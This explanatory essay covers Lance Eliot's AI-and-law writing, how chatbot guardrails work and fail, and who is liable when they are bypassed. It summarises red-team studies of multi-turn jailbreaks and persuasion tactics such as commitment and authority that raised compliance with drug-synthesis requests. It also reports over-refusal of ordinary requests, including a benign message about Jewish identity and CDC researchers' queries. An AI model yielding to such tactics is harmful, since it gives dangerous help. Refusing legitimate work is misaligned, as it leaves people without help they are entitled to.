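# Lance Eliot on Jailbreaking Generative AI and the Limits of Guardrails

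## Who Lance Eliot is and what Eliot has written on guardrails

Lance Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who writes a Forbes column on the ethics and law of artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also written for lawyers about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. AI makers, the companies that train these models and set their content rules, try to prevent outputs such as hate speech or help with crimes. Some users treat getting around these restrictions as a game. When one of them succeeds, a legal question arises about whether the user, the AI maker, or the deployer (a business that has built the model into its own product) is responsible for the output.

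### Guardrails, refusals and jailbreaks

A prompt is the text a user gives a chatbot. A guardrail is any training, filter or rule meant to keep a model from producing prohibited content. Training changes the model, while a filter can sit outside it and screen its inputs or outputs.

When a guardrail works, the user often gets a refusal, a reply that declines the request. In a mild example printed by Fortune (2023), ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock because "it is illegal and can be used for unlawful purposes." The problem is that a burglar, a hobbyist and someone locked out of their own garden shed could all type the same prompt. A refusal of a legitimate request is called an over-refusal.

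A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its guardrails are meant to block. Fortune profiled a prolific writer of jailbreaks, Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, who compared writing them to a video game. If Albert had reworked the lock question until ChatGPT explained the pins and the tension wrench, that would have been a jailbreak, even though the information is harmless to most people who want it. The term applies whenever a user gets past a guardrail, regardless of the user's motives or how much damage the answer could do. Eliot's articles from 2023 deal with a different sort of failure, in which a chatbot malfunctions without being jailbroken, such as by insulting a customer who asked an ordinary question.

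### Career and publications

Eliot runs Techbrium, through which he advises law firms about AI. He was a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI laboratory, and has also been a technology executive and a venture capitalist. In 2020 he was a fellow at CodeX, Stanford University's center for legal informatics, a position his National Law Review biography lists as past. According to the same biography, his Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, and this one gives no method for the count.

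Eliot's books moved from self-driving cars to law. He published *AI Guardian Angels for Deep AI Trustworthiness* in 2016, a book on self-driving cars in 2017, and *Artificial Intelligence and LegalTech Essentials* in 2019. *AI and Legal Reasoning Essentials* came next, and New Law Journal's *Dr Lance Eliot* page lists it as his most recent book. In December 2019 he used his Forbes column to explain two of the levels by which engineers rate self-driving vehicles, and by the summer of 2020 he was applying the same idea to lawyers.

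He did this in a series of papers that he posted in August and September 2020 to arXiv, a public server for research papers. The papers share one scale of machine ability. They include *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice*, *The Next Era of American Law*, *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, *AI and Legal Argumentation*, *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, and *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law*, which is about who may lawfully do legal work.

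### The scale of AI legal reasoning

Eliot (2020) argued in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* that the legal industry had no agreed way of rating its software, so vendors could make nearly any claim about what their products did. Carmakers already had a scale, the six levels of driving automation that the Society of Automotive Engineers publishes. Eliot adapted it to AI legal reasoning and added a seventh level at the top.

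| Level | Name | Eliot's examples | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Plain-language queries, machine learning for predicting cases | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
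| 4 | Domain autonomous | Independent legal reasoning in one field of law | None yet |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Independent legal reasoning in every field of law | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability | Indeterminate |

Eliot started his scale for machine legal reasoning with the minimum of two levels, none and some. He added a top level, another above it in case AI someday surpasses human intelligence, and a fifth to separate ordinary office automation from real autonomy. He then reached seven by dividing ordinary automation into simple and advanced, and partial autonomy into semi-autonomous and domain autonomous. He acknowledged that critics call "semi-autonomous" a slippery category, but kept it because real products fall between advanced automation and domain autonomy.

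A Level 4 system could, for example, handle bankruptcies from start to finish with no lawyer involved. If the bankrupt client were also getting divorced and had a visa about to expire, that system could not help with either problem, whereas a Level 5 system would deal with all three and with how they affect one another. The distinction comes from the driving standard, under which a Level 4 car drives itself only in certain places or conditions and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

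The scale's weak spot is that nobody has settled what counts as a field of law. Eliot recognized that someone could divide the law into ever smaller subdomains until autonomy in one of them became trivial, and then advertise a Level 4 product. He answered that the driving standard also leaves its conditions open and people still use it. For the border between Levels 2 and 3, he relied on a test of reasonableness. This is only half convincing, because the scale was supposed to expose inflated claims, and a loose border is where a vendor would inflate one. Eliot also reported others' worry that a vendor who claimed Level 4 might face legal liability if the product fell short, and he left that question to later research.

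In a companion paper, *Turing Test and the Practice of Law*, Eliot (2020) asked how anyone would know that a system had reached autonomy, and proposed a legal version of Alan Turing's 1950 test. In Turing's version, a questioner interviews a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Eliot restricted the questions to legal reasoning and allowed for several questioners, since one person could hardly cover all of it. He also thought the human contestant would probably need a computer, but with limits on access to AI, because otherwise the test would compare the machine with itself.

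Both papers are about competence. The scale ranks a system by how much legal reasoning it can do without a lawyer and doesn't cover what the system should refuse to do. Two Level 5 systems would rank the same even if one had strict guardrails and the other had none.

### Eliot on warnings, prompts and harmful output

Eliot's Forbes columns, where he is most likely to have written about jailbreaks, were not available to consult. This account of his views is based on the two papers just described and on two articles from March 2023, one for a legal news site and one for a directory of legal technology. Neither article uses the word "jailbreak" or "guardrail." That is not enough to conclude that Eliot has ignored the subject, and still less to guess what he thinks of it.

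Outside Forbes, the largest body of Eliot's journalism is in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper whose full texts are available only to subscribers. Its *Lance Eliot* page lists about seventy columns between July 2020 and December 2022, and none of their titles mention jailbreaks, guardrails or refusals. The closest are "When AI is the criminal" and "Adapting our laws to rein in AI before things get woefully out of hand," both from the summer of 2021. The absence of these topics means little, because all but one of the columns appeared before ChatGPT was released, when few lawyers had access to a chatbot they could jailbreak.

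Grace (2024), in *Prompt Tips and Query Refinements*, gave a second-hand account of a Forbes column in which Eliot collected techniques for writing prompts. According to Grace, the column first advised keeping a prompt simple and direct so that the AI does not misread it. Grace also quoted a passage in which Eliot treated all the techniques as equal and numbered them only for convenience. Grace was critical of the column and wondered whether a machine had written some of it. The account does not discuss prompts meant to defeat a guardrail, so it shows only that Eliot was interested in getting useful answers from a model.

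The first of the two articles is *ChatGPT and Other AI Programs Aid and Muddle Access to Justice*, a commentary Eliot published in JURIST on March 7, 2023. He asked whether generative AI would help people who cannot get a lawyer, and concluded that it would do some good and some harm. One harm is that a chatbot will probably answer a legal question with little sign that the answer is unreliable. The answer may contain errors or invented facts, and Eliot thought a non-lawyer was unlikely to tell the sound parts from the fabricated ones. He also believed that the models of the time had been trained on almost no real legal material, so they could easily pick up legal myths from the web.

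Here he came closest to the subject of guardrails. Some AI makers, he wrote, had begun adding a clause warning users to disregard the legal advice and see a human lawyer. He reported that this protection seemed "dubious to some." He did not quite adopt that view himself, although his own remark about non-lawyers suggests a similar doubt. Such a warning is also weaker than a refusal, because the user still gets the answer and can ignore the warning.

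Eliot argued the other side in his own voice. He wrote that search engines already give the public a mix of good and bad legal information. A chatbot adds conversation, and can turn legal language into plain words and help people work out what their problem is at any hour. This matters more in what Eliot called legal deserts, parts of the United States with too few lawyers. He expected chatbots to create more work for lawyers, because people who learn about their rights look for someone to enforce them.

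Eliot did not consider the stricter option, in which an AI maker has its model refuse all legal questions, but his argument counts against it. If the main benefit goes to people without access to a lawyer, a blanket refusal would deprive them the most, and the warning clause seems a tolerable compromise despite its faults.

In the commentary, Eliot also firmly denied that generative AI is sentient and repeated the field's phrase "stochastic parrot," meaning a program that mimics human language from patterns in what people have written. He disliked even the word "hallucination" for invented facts, because it makes the software sound human. On this view, a refusal is text the model produces because its training made that text likely, not an act of conscience.

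Three days later, Eliot (2023) published *Practical Use Of Generative AI For Legal Services And Law Practices*, an article for the LawNext directory on what lawyers should do about the technology. He recommended using it to brainstorm, draft, review documents, summarize them, and turn legal language into plain English. He also explained that the program picks each word semi-randomly from the likely candidates, so the same question nearly always produces a different essay. He didn't apply this to guardrails, but it implies that a single refusal is poor evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

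The article ends by urging lawyers to learn AI before rivals who know it overtake them. It also reuses the scale of legal reasoning, now with six levels and without the superhuman one. Eliot put the software used in ordinary law offices on the border between Levels 2 and 3, and described Level 4 as still in the laboratory.

Eliot listed eleven faults of generative AI, most of them familiar, such as errors, plagiarism, and leaks of confidential material. Near the end of the list, he warned that it might "spout out hate speech" or manipulate the person it is talking to, two faults that AI makers build guardrails to prevent. He did not attribute these warnings to anyone else.

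He then applied the list to a deployer, a business that puts generative AI into a consumer product. Depending on how the business had set it up, the system might direct hate speech at customers or miscalculate and overcharge them. Eliot argued that lawyers must keep out of trouble in their own use of AI, for instance by not entering client secrets into a chatbot, and should warn clients about the legal exposure of deploying it.

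Eliot's advice is sensible but incomplete. He told lawyers that the legal exposure exists, but not how a court should divide it between the company that trained the model and the company that deployed it to customers. The customer in his example is a bystander who gets abuse or a wrong bill. He did not discuss a customer who spends an hour deliberately trying to make the chatbot say something vile and succeeds.

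## How guardrails work and how far they hold

Several guardrails may stop such a customer, and no single company controls all of them. The AI maker trains the model to refuse. Both the AI maker and the deployer can give the model standing instructions and put separate filters around it.

### Training a model to refuse

Before safety training, a model will continue almost any text. The AI maker collects requests it wants the model to decline, has people rate the model's replies, and adjusts the model until it is likely to refuse similar requests. This works well against blunt requests. Cisco researcher Aman Priyanshu said in *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published by Communications of the ACM, that the method became less effective once automated techniques arrived.

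Nobody can write down every form a bad request might take, so the company trains on a sample and hopes the model learns the reason behind the refusals. The model may learn something shallower. Suppose nearly all the refused examples about some poison were short questions that named it. A model could fit those examples perfectly by refusing short questions that name the poison. Training would not correct this, because the shallow rule and the right rule give the same refusals on the training examples. The two rules give different results only when someone makes the same request in a form the examples did not cover.

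Research on the internal workings of models fits this account. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, summarized earlier work in which refusal behaves like a simple decision that is sensitive to surface features of the prompt. Models also encode that decision separately from their assessment of whether the request is harmful, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

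The same fault produces over-refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes a message from a user who was proud to be Jewish and loved their people. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to respond because a reply might seem discriminatory. The message was not hostile, so mentioning a religious group was probably enough to trigger the refusal.

Chance also affects whether a model refuses. Eliot's point about semi-random word choice implies that a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. Jordan's data allow a rough check of this. He sent six models about 7,000 prompts from public test sets, leaving out the plainly harmful ones, and tried the refused prompts four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew both refusals and answers, so the implication holds, but for few of these prompts.

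### Instructions and filters

Deployers often set guardrails without any training, by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank might tell its chatbot to discuss only accounts and to pass investment questions to staff. Such instructions can cover things the AI maker had no reason to prohibit, since investment tips may be acceptable in a general chatbot but a serious problem in a bank's. However, the model receives the instructions as text, just as it receives the user's messages, and nothing forces it to give them priority.

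How much a system prompt's wording affects refusals depends heavily on the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 36 biology prompts under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. A business that rewrites its system prompt to sound friendlier could therefore change what its chatbot refuses without meaning to. These results support Eliot's point that a business's setup matters.

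Filters are often small models called classifiers. An input filter checks the prompt before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A user cannot persuade a filter to change its decision, because the filter takes no part in the conversation. An input filter would probably let an innocent-looking prompt through, but an output filter can still stop a harmful answer to it.

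Filters also have limits. A filter that checks each message separately can pass a series of harmless-looking messages that add up to something harmful. A classifier learns from examples, as the main model does, so it too can miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Like the main model, a filter cannot tell a burglar from a hobbyist when both type the same prompt.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The company wrote rules about what Claude should and should not answer, and trained the classifiers on artificial examples. In Priyanshu's illustration, Claude will answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas. Mrinank Sharma, who leads Anthropic's safeguards research, said the aim was to make a jailbreak take enough effort to deter most people, and did not call the system bulletproof. That standard is reasonable, but less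 comforting where one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic.

External filtering may also explain why the Anthropic models in RefusalBench varied so little. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, Weidener and colleagues found that all of the Anthropic models' refusals were blocks by a content filter. If a filter does the refusing, a new instruction to the model behind it will not change much.

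### How guardrails hold up under pressure

The most widely reported recent test comes from Cisco, a networking and security company. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in July that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline also gives an attack success rate of 88%. This matches the highest rate in a broader Cisco study from May, which tested many kinds of prohibited content, so it should not be read as the chance that a chatbot will help with a bioweapon.

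In that study, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 attacks over several turns, in which an attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns.

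| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and the Claude models look about equally safe on single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded more often against GPT-5.4. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, attacks over several turns succeeded less often than single prompts. An attacker with several turns should do at least as well as one with a single prompt, so the two sets of attacks must differ in more than length. The gap between the columns is therefore an imperfect measure of how much persistence helps an attacker.

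A single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The 88.30% rate is for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, and turning it on cut the rate to 43.47%. Cisco also found that hate speech was among the content types where single prompts most often succeeded. This is only partly relevant to Eliot's warning about hate speech, because his example was an ordinary customer and Cisco's prompts were attacks.

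Cisco, which sells guardrails that run outside the model, concluded that companies need them, but its summary gives no comparable figures for models that have them. Still, there is a strong case for adding safeguards to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. In Cisco's earlier study of eight such models, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, the researchers thought the makers of three of the weaker models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen, had probably expected developers to add guardrails themselves.

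An attacker doesn't need much technical skill either. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on models. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, such as authority and commitment, they compared a prompt that used the principle with a similar prompt that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, 126,000 in all.

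Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, while liking raised it only from 19% to 26%. The researchers cautioned against using these results to rank the principles, since much depended on how they had worded each prompt.

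Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, because a persuasive prompt cannot show an effect where a model always does one or the other. The 35.3% therefore doesn't measure how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. The main finding is the increase in compliance, which Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* overstated. It reported that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance, whereas the pooled percentages give slightly less than double.

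Newer models seem harder to persuade. In the group's preliminary study of an older model, GPT-4o mini, persuasion had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. But that study also used an easier request, so the models have probably improved less than the two results suggest. Meincke said he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

### Over-refusal

An AI maker could stop every jailbreak by having its model refuse every request, so any measure of guardrails has to include how many legitimate requests they block.

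In February 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) reviewed six chatbots for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank. They asked for arguments and Facebook posts on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether transgender women should compete in women's tournaments. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, and were often willing to argue one side but not the other. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt described this evidence as anecdotal. It is also out of date, because the think tank wrote in *That Violates My Policies* (2025) that some models had become more open by April 2025.

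Later measurements show that over-refusal is patchier. Jordan found that current models rarely refuse the prompts in older over-refusal test sets, so those sets are nearly useless for telling models apart. AI makers may have fixed the problem in general, or only for well-known tests.

Guardrails treat political speech unevenly. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models to write material critical of governments. *An Export We Don't Want* reports a refusal rate of 34% for countries that restrict such criticism and 14% for countries that permit it. Some models cited a policy against criticizing any world leader, then criticized leaders of the permissive countries. A deployer inherits this behavior with the model. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* points out that users of the resulting products may not know that it affects them.

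Refusal rates vary most between models in biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 research prompts in groups of three. Each group used the same task with three different targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly controlled organism or a toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

A low refusal rate was not always a good sign. DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost none of the research prompts, but it also refused only one of 75 attempts at prompts that every model should decline. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 and was the best at separating the riskiest research prompts from the benign ones, although six models refused more often overall. This comparison needs some care because even the riskiest research prompts had a legitimate purpose, and a scientist working on a vaccine would count refusing them as a failure.

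### What a stricter filter costs

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are legitimate. A filter gives each prompt a risk score, and the company chooses the score above which the filter blocks a prompt.

| Setting (invented) | Harmful prompts missed | Legitimate prompts refused | Legitimate share of all refusals |
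|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 300 | 495 | 41% |
| Medium | 100 | 1,980 | 69% |
| Strict | 20 | 7,920 | 89% |

Moving from loose to medium stops 200 more harmful prompts but refuses 1,485 more legitimate ones, about seven for each harmful prompt stopped. Moving from medium to strict stops only 80 more harmful prompts and refuses another 5,940 legitimate ones, a ratio of about 74 to one. The ratio rises because looser settings already catch the harmful prompts that are easiest to recognize, and those that remain look much like ordinary ones. Legitimate users also vastly outnumber people who send harmful prompts, so even a small error rate on legitimate prompts produces many refusals.

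Whether 74 is too many depends on the subject. It would be absurd for lock-picking, but an AI maker might gladly accept it for biological weapons, which is a good reason to set filters topic by topic. Even then, the filters may block the wrong people. Constantin's article on the Cisco tests reported that Claude answered testers seeking information about biological weapons, but also that it had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were trying to contain a hantavirus outbreak.

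The table shows one filter at three settings. A better filter, or a better-trained model, can reduce both errors together. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both across 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On one test set, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). These are mostly small, older models, and the unsafe-answer rates varied considerably depending on which AI model judged the replies. But the differences are large enough that a company whose chatbot refuses many harmless requests can't assume those refusals make it safer.

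## Who is responsible when a guardrail is bypassed

### Blame and liability

Some users will get past any chatbot's guardrails, and some of what they obtain will hurt people. Moral blame for that harm is separate from legal liability, which can mean damages or prison. Blame depends mainly on what people knew, intended and could have prevented. Liability also depends on whether they owed the victim a duty. A company can owe damages for a defective product even if everyone who worked on it was careful.

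Criminal law ties responsibility most closely to blame. A crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act, and an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ad site, rewrote prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators, and prosecutors won convictions against three of its officers at trial. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for online pharmacies it knew to be illegal, but FedEx had treated those pharmacies like any other customer, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. An AI maker that knows some people jailbreak its model looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

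What a defendant knew matters more when the charge is recklessness. The California Supreme Court considered the case of a dog owner whose animals killed a neighbor after some 30 earlier incidents, and held that awareness of endangering someone's life was enough for the malice that murder requires. Indiana prosecutors had earlier made a related argument against Ford over a deadly fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. They claimed that executives knew of the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company.

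The chatbot itself can't be blamed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, rather than the AI agent, gains access to a computer. Techdirt observed that it is hard to work out which person that is.

### The user

xAI set out the case against the user in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man who was already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the suit as one of the first of its kind. xAI alleged that he opened accounts under false names and, when Grok refused his prompts, kept rewording them until it turned ordinary photographs into sexual images. If that is true, the refusals make his position much worse, because nobody rewords a refused prompt over and over by accident.

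A counterargument is that the method xAI describes is very ordinary. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* raises the question of whether a company should release an image model whose guardrails a persistent amateur can bypass. The user's guilt also doesn't settle what xAI owes the people in the photographs. They never agreed to its terms of service, and the damages it is seeking would go to xAI.

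Much of what Grok produced wasn't the result of a jailbreak. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in January that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes made Grok do something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. But Fortune (2026) reported that many users had simply tagged Grok on X and asked it to edit pictures from other people's profiles. A company can hardly blame users for defeating a guardrail that would not have stopped a casual request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them depicting children. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*, the center extrapolated these figures from a sample of 20,000 images.

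Sometimes the user is the victim. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI responded that he had broken its rules, including one against bypassing safety measures, and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times.

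That number helps both sides. It shows that a guardrail was working. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes a complaint in which the family alleged that OpenAI could identify dangerous conversations and stop them. A hundred referrals are good evidence that it could identify them.

### The AI maker

In *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, a 2025 article for a Minnesota law journal, Butler argued that suing AI makers for product liability is a better remedy than pursuing each user who misuses a model. A maker can build a guardrail once and prevent harm by many users, and the threat of a suit gives it a reason to do so before anyone gets hurt.

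This argument about incentives is persuasive, but it would be just as persuasive if the user were entirely to blame. It also leaves out over-refusal. A maker that can be sued for a harmful answer, but seldom for an unhelpful refusal, can protect itself in an obvious way, by refusing more requests, including legitimate ones.

One of the two main ways a victim can sue is for negligence, which requires showing that the maker owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused the injury. A successful jailbreak doesn't prove carelessness, since even the most careful makers haven't managed to stop them all. Causation is also hard to prove, because the user's deliberate act comes between the maker's conduct and the injury. A court may treat that act as the real cause, especially if the maker could not have foreseen it.

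Under strict product liability, the victim has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Rinkerman (2026) wrote in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that most states recognize defects in design, manufacture, and warnings. A weak guardrail would be a design defect. But courts have generally not counted ideas and words as products. One court dismissed a suit over a stabbing that the video game Mortal Kombat had allegedly inspired, because the harm came from the game's expressive content.

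The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son took his own life in February 2024. He had grown attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. The company argued that it provided a service and that product liability does not cover intangible ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from its defects rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

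A failed guardrail is hard to place on that line, because the failure is in the design but the injury comes through the words. *Garcia* doesn't resolve this, because it concerned a lack of guardrails rather than a jailbreak. Conway decided only that the allegations were sufficient to proceed, and the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, before any trial.

OpenAI is now contesting the same point in Florida. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued the company on behalf of the estate of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. She alleged negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it. She based the entrustment claim on OpenAI's ability to suspend the gunman's account. OpenAI responded that it could not have known the gunman's plans and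 had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October OpenAI added that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The last argument is reasonable for facts that anyone could look up. It is weaker after a jailbreak, because a maker that trained its model to refuse a request evidently foresaw that the answer could be dangerous. But if courts treated every guardrail as an admission that the maker foresaw danger, makers would reduce their legal risk by building fewer guardrails.

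State governments have found ways around some of these difficulties. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and they point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Because the alleged wrong is what OpenAI told the public, the states have less need to trace a particular injury to a particular answer.

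Legislatures can also ban a capability outright. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law against "nudification," the use of AI to make nude images of real people. xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect on August 1. In September a judge again refused to block it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The decision was not a final ruling on whether the law is valid, and MPR News (2026) reported that xAI would seek review by a federal appeals court. The Next Web reported that the European Union has also agreed to ban intimate deepfakes made without consent.

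### Section 230 and free speech

The first of an AI maker's two broader defenses is Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A jailbreak gives the maker an unusually good argument for immunity, since the user had the idea and persuaded the model to drop its refusal. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, xAI's complaint called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control." That description fits the argument well, because courts have cited the neutrality of a service's tools as a reason to grant immunity.

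The closest ruling so far goes against the makers. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's generative AI to write fraudulent ads. In March 2026 the judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompting, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta." On the same day he granted immunity in a companion case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

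*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one reading, in which Section 230 does not cover new text from a model but may still cover text copied word for word from the user. The investors still lost in June. They had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements, and that argument turned their case into a securities claim, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

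*Bouck* is an early-stage decision by one trial court. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's review, found that courts had reached varying conclusions on generative AI and had set no fixed rule. Makers can also argue that a model only rearranges what other people have written. A column in the Daily Journal, following the law professor Eugene Volokh, replied that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, yet can still be liable for defamation.

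Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argued that liability for a model's output depends on how the system works. They distinguished between a basic model, one that only quotes sources, one that retrieves documents before it writes, and one trained further with human feedback. A system limited to quotations is the easiest to defend as a carrier of other people's content, but it is much less useful. Henderson and his co-authors opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and warned courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. That warning applies to guardrails, because a court that treated safety training as a contribution to whatever the model later wrote would penalize the companies that did the training.

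The second defense is the First Amendment. Courts had dismissed earlier suits over music, films and video games, and Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to those. Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive information, but declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, leaving the question open. Even a ruling that output is speech would not protect all of it, because the First Amendment does not cover speech integral to a crime.

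The two defenses are also hard to combine. A maker that calls the output its own speech strengthens its First Amendment claim, but it also concedes that it created the content, which defeats its Section 230 defense.

### The deployer

A deployer decides to offer the chatbot to the public, writes its instructions and profits from it. The deployer can usually also add filters and read the logs. The law professor Jane Bambauer, quoted by OODA Loop, did not think that companies relying on AI for content and judgment calls could avoid all liability. A jury would think poorly of a company that had never asked what happens when its guardrails fail. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, advises companies to ask this question and to document their other controls.

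In the deployer's defense, it did not train the model and generally can't inspect or repair it. *Garcia* suggests that liability can extend to suppliers. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google was liable as a component maker, because it had supplied technology on which Character.AI was built. An AI maker whose model is used in another company's product is in a similar position.

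The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would put most of the burden on the developer. It would make developers liable for products that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner," which describes many jailbreaks. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. There is a good argument that a system prompt can be a substantial modification for models whose refusal rates vary widely with its wording. The bill also defines "deployer" to include people who use a product for themselves, so a victim might be able to sue a jailbreaker under the same provision.

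Eliot's advice to lawyers left open how liability should be divided. His 2020 paper *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* is not about jailbreaks, but it comes closer to the question of who is responsible for a machine's advice. Eliot argued that the profession defines the practice of law largely as whatever lawyers do. By that definition, an AI system may not give legal advice, however good, because it is not a lawyer. He called this reasoning circular and doubted that it would last as AI improves.

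Eliot proposed assessing systems at each level of his autonomy scale against nine factors. Some concern the advice and the adviser's qualifications, and others concern accountability, including the duty of care, enforceable rules of conduct, exposure to malpractice claims, and legal liability. The accountability factors are useful for thinking about a deployer's responsibility because they list what a client gives up by consulting a chatbot instead of a lawyer. If a tenant bypasses a housing charity chatbot's refusal to give legal advice and the advice is wrong, there is no lawyer to discipline or sue for malpractice.

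### A hypothetical case

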